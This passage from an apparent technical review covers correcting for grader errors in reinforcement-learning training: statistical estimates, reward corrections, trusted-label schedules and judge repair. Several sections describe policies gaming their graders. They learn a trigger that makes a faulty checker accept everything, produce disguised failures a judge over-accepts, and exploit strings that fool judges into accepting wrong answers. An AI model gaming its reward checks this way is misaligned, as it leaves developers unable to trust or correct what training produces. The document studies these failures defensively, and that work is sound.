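For example, a model judge accepts 58% of 10,000 replies, and people label 200 of them. They reject 25 replies that the judge accepted and accept 5 that it rejected. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (5 − 25)/200, or −10 points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 48%. Its standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 345 replies to get the same precision.

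The estimate is unbiased even if the judge's errors are systematic, because a random sample contains those errors about as often as the full set does. If people instead label only the replies that look suspicious, the average difference will be wrong unless the developer reweights it.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse than the human labels alone. If half of the replies are good and the judge agrees with people 53% of the time, the differences vary almost twice as much as the labels do. A refinement of the method therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the sample. With the best weight and plenty of machine grades, *n* human labels are worth

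*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels. For a safety judge that is 57% accurate on a balanced set and flags half of it, ρ is 0.14, so 200 labels become worth about 204. On disputed replies, then, thousands of free machine grades save the developer four human labels.

Landesberg and Narayan could have corrected their cheap judge's average score for the deliberately unhelpful policy in a similar way. But their trusted scores came from GPT-5, so the corrected average would reflect any mistakes GPT-5 made.

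### Correcting the reward

Cai and colleagues apply the same algebra to the reward for a single output. Their backward correction replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − α)/*J*, so it needs both error rates. Their forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, β, and assigns β to accepted outputs and β − 1 to rejected ones. The table shows both corrections for a grader with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2.

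| | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if accepted | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Reward if rejected | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average for a good output | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for a bad output | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction makes the average rewards equal to those from a perfect grader. On average, the forward correction directly affects only bad outputs. It makes them less likely, which makes good ones more likely because the probabilities must sum to 1.

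Neither correction identifies which verdicts were wrong. Both give every accepted output the same reward and every rejected output the same lower reward. The usual recipe, which subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, would therefore turn the corrected rewards back into the original advantages. Cai and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation and, in the forward version, by not subtracting the mean either. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. When the grader rejects all eight outputs in a group, the policy learns nothing under the usual recipe, but the forward version gives each output −0.8.

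The backward correction is sensitive to the rates it is given. Cai and colleagues trained with true rates of 10% and 20% but gave the correction other values. Overestimating the rates hurt performance because it makes the estimated *J* too small, which increases the noise in the rewards. The forward correction scored about the same across estimates of β near the true 20%.

### A second checker for rejected answers

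To estimate β during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to TinyV, a checker model with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the rules accept 480 of 1,000 answers and reject 520. About 52 of the rejected answers go to TinyV, which accepts 12. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 120 false rejections, so β is 120/(120 + 480), or 20%. The method averages this estimate with earlier ones to track β as the policy changes.

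The calculation assumes that the rule checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. If 4 of the 12 overturned answers were really wrong, β would be 14%. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported. TinyV is a second automated grader, and no person labels anything in this procedure.

Both corrections produced large gains on artificial errors. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections added at random, training with either one worked almost as well as training with a clean checker. Both also prevented the damage to other skills, and the Llama model kept its original score on school science questions. In a harder test, the false acceptance rate was 20%, and the false rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6 on six mathematics benchmarks after uncorrected training, 31.2 with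 the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

The uncorrected result is odd because it is below the untrained model's score of 20.3. *J* was at least 0.35 for every format, and at that level Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the model would still improve, but more slowly. Something else may have gone wrong in the uncorrected training, and if so, the comparison overstates the benefit of the corrections.

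The gains were smaller on a real checker's natural errors. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks. "Rechecks" means that an answer earned the reward if TinyV overturned the checker's decision on it.

| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | Model judge | Rules with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
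| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It needed few rechecks, about 8,300 in the run with the smallest Qwen model. With eight attempts per problem, however, it scored higher than the rule checker for two models and slightly lower for the other two.

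Rechecks without the correction lowered the score for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers. The forward correction then added 2.0 to 3.8 points, although it only rescales and shifts the rewards. Its results barely depended on the value of β, so part of this gain may come from the different treatment of groups rather than from knowing the error rate. A run with the same treatment of groups and a deliberately uninformative β would help separate the two effects.

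### Wrong labels defeat the correction

The forward correction did not consistently help when Zhu and Kang tried it on answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes. This is because an accepted output gets exactly 1 more than a rejected one at every value of β, as the table of rewards shows. When the key for a question contains the model's most common mistake, that mistake is accepted and the right answer is rejected, so the mistake earns the higher reward.

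The result was similar for errors that human annotators had made in a database-query dataset. Models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on repaired labels, while models trained without it were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the correction than without it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that relabelling was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys.

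### Using a trusted checker on some steps

A developer can occasionally replace the fast grader's rewards with trusted ones instead of adjusting them. Egashira and colleagues repeated some of their planted-error arithmetic experiments, but used the error-free checker's rewards on some training steps. When the planted error normally caused a plateau, one trusted step in every 10 was enough for the policy to keep improving, with a delay. When the error normally caused a collapse, that schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took one trusted step in every 2.

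In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty checker accepted everything. A group of identical rewards provides no training signal, so from then on the policy learned almost entirely from the trusted steps.

This explains why a plateau is easier to repair. On a plateau, the faulty steps no longer give the policy any training signal, so even a few trusted steps determine which way it moves. When an error causes collapse, the faulty steps still reward bad answers. A wrong answer with the trigger gets a reward of 1 on a faulty step and 0 on a trusted one, so its average reward is 0.9 if one step in 10 is trusted and 0.5 if every second step is. These averages fit the earlier runs in which the "python" error occurred only some of the time.

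Each run had 500 steps with 256 answers per step, so a schedule that uses trusted labels on one step in 10 needs 12,800 verdicts, and one that uses them on every second step needs 64,000. For comparison, the whole human-labelled set in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has 6,642 replies. At two minutes per verdict, people would need more than 400 hours for the first schedule and more than 2,000 for the second.

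Such a schedule is impractical for slow outcomes, even if the labels are free. If labels took three months to arrive, a run that waited for them at each of its 50 trusted steps would last more than 12 years.

### Choosing which problems to label

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from training without an answer key, where the policy supplies its own pseudo-labels, typically by treating its most common answer to a problem as correct. Suppose a policy answers a problem 16 times. One wrong answer appears twice, the right answer appears once, and the other 13 are wrong and all different. The grader correctly rejects those 13, so 81% of its verdicts are right. But it rewards the repeated mistake and rejects the only correct answer, so *J* is negative and training reinforces the mistake.

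Gupta and Joshi report that this kind of training often collapses. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

Wang and colleagues obtain true labels for a small share of the problems and keep pseudo-labels for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

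Arithmetic makes this plausible. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on about 26% of the problems in MATH-500. At that error rate, a set of 1,000 problems would have 260 wrong pseudo-labels. Labeling 200 problems at random would correct about 52 of them and confirm 148 answers that were already right. If all 200 labels went to problems with wrong pseudo-labels, 60 would remain wrong.

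The developer can't choose perfectly which pseudo-labels to correct, because the choice comes before the true label is known. Wang and colleagues estimate how reliable each pseudo-label is and where a correction would help most. The policy's confidence is an unsafe guide because a policy that keeps making the same mistake looks confident.

Targeting also works for test suites. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Zhang (2026), who examined 16 sample programs per task to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false acceptances.

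### Repairing the judge

Using a trusted label to improve the judge can affect every later reward, while using it in training corrects only one. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that reads the record of an agent's work and decides whether the agent succeeded. In a typical false acceptance, the judge accepts a record in which the agent checks the customer's identity, explains its plan and politely confirms a booking that failed.

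Quinn and colleagues changed only the judge's rubric, not its weights. They used 173 records with known outcomes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and 160 from WebShop, a simulated shop. On τ-bench, a program determines the outcome by comparing the final database with the correct one. To search for a better rubric, they had a language model review the judge's verdicts on some of the records and propose new wordings. They kept the wording that produced the verdicts closest to the true outcomes on a separate set of records. The judge then applied this rubric to records from new tasks, without access to the database.

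On τ-bench, the false acceptance rate fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the new one. This is a reduction of one third, though the researchers call it roughly half. The difference is only three records, as the percentages fit a fall from 9 to 6 out of 52. The new rubric made no mistakes that the generic one had avoided, so it wasn't just stricter with everything. Still, if the rubrics were equally good, a three-to-zero split would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. On WebShop, where outcomes are scored instead of marked pass or fail, the new rubric ranked records slightly better, but the generic rubric's scores were closer to the true ones.

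The search rewarded overall agreement, so any drop in false acceptances was a side effect. A developer who cares mainly about false acceptances could give them more weight. The search also produces a readable rubric, so people can spot a criterion that makes no sense or add one that is missing.

Quinn and colleagues used the judge only for evaluation, so we don't know whether the improvement would survive training against it. Gupta and Joshi describe another repair, and this one was tested by training a policy against the judge. Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75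 to 31% of the time, so a longer training run or a more capable policy might exploit weaknesses the repair didn't cover.

### Exploitable, changing and disputed errors

In the earlier example of disguised failures, the grader accepts 90% of good outputs and 95% of disguised failures, but its false acceptance rate at the start of training is only 10.4%. If training later produces 60% good outputs and 40% disguised failures, the grader accepts 92% of outputs. Correcting this with the original error rates gives an estimated share of good outputs of (0.92 − 0.104)/0.796, or 102.5%. This is impossible, so the developer can at least tell that the rates are out of date. With 70% good outputs and 30% disguised failures, the grader would accept 91.5%, and the corrected estimate would again exceed 100%.

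Prediction-powered inference with 200 new human labels would give about 60% in the first case, with a standard error of roughly 4 points. That estimate is accurate, but it doesn't change what the policy learns. Even with the backward correction, a disguised failure would receive 1.06 on average and a good output 1.00, so training would still favour the failures. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either of Cai and colleagues' corrections against an error the policy can exploit.

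Developers have to measure the grader's error rates repeatedly on what the policy currently writes. A random sample may still miss an exploit in its early stages. If the exploit appears in 0.5% of outputs, a random sample of 200 labeled outputs has a 37% chance of containing no example. When labels take a year to arrive, developers can correct the pass rate for last year's policy but not for the one now in training.

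All of these methods also treat the trusted label as correct. If raters from one group would accept 70% of a policy's replies and raters from another would accept 55%, prediction-powered inference can estimate either figure precisely, but the developer still has to decide which one to use. Targeted labelling may make this problem more visible, because the replies on which a grader is least reliable are probably often ones that people dispute. A developer who spends the labelling budget on those replies may mostly buy labels that conflict with each other.
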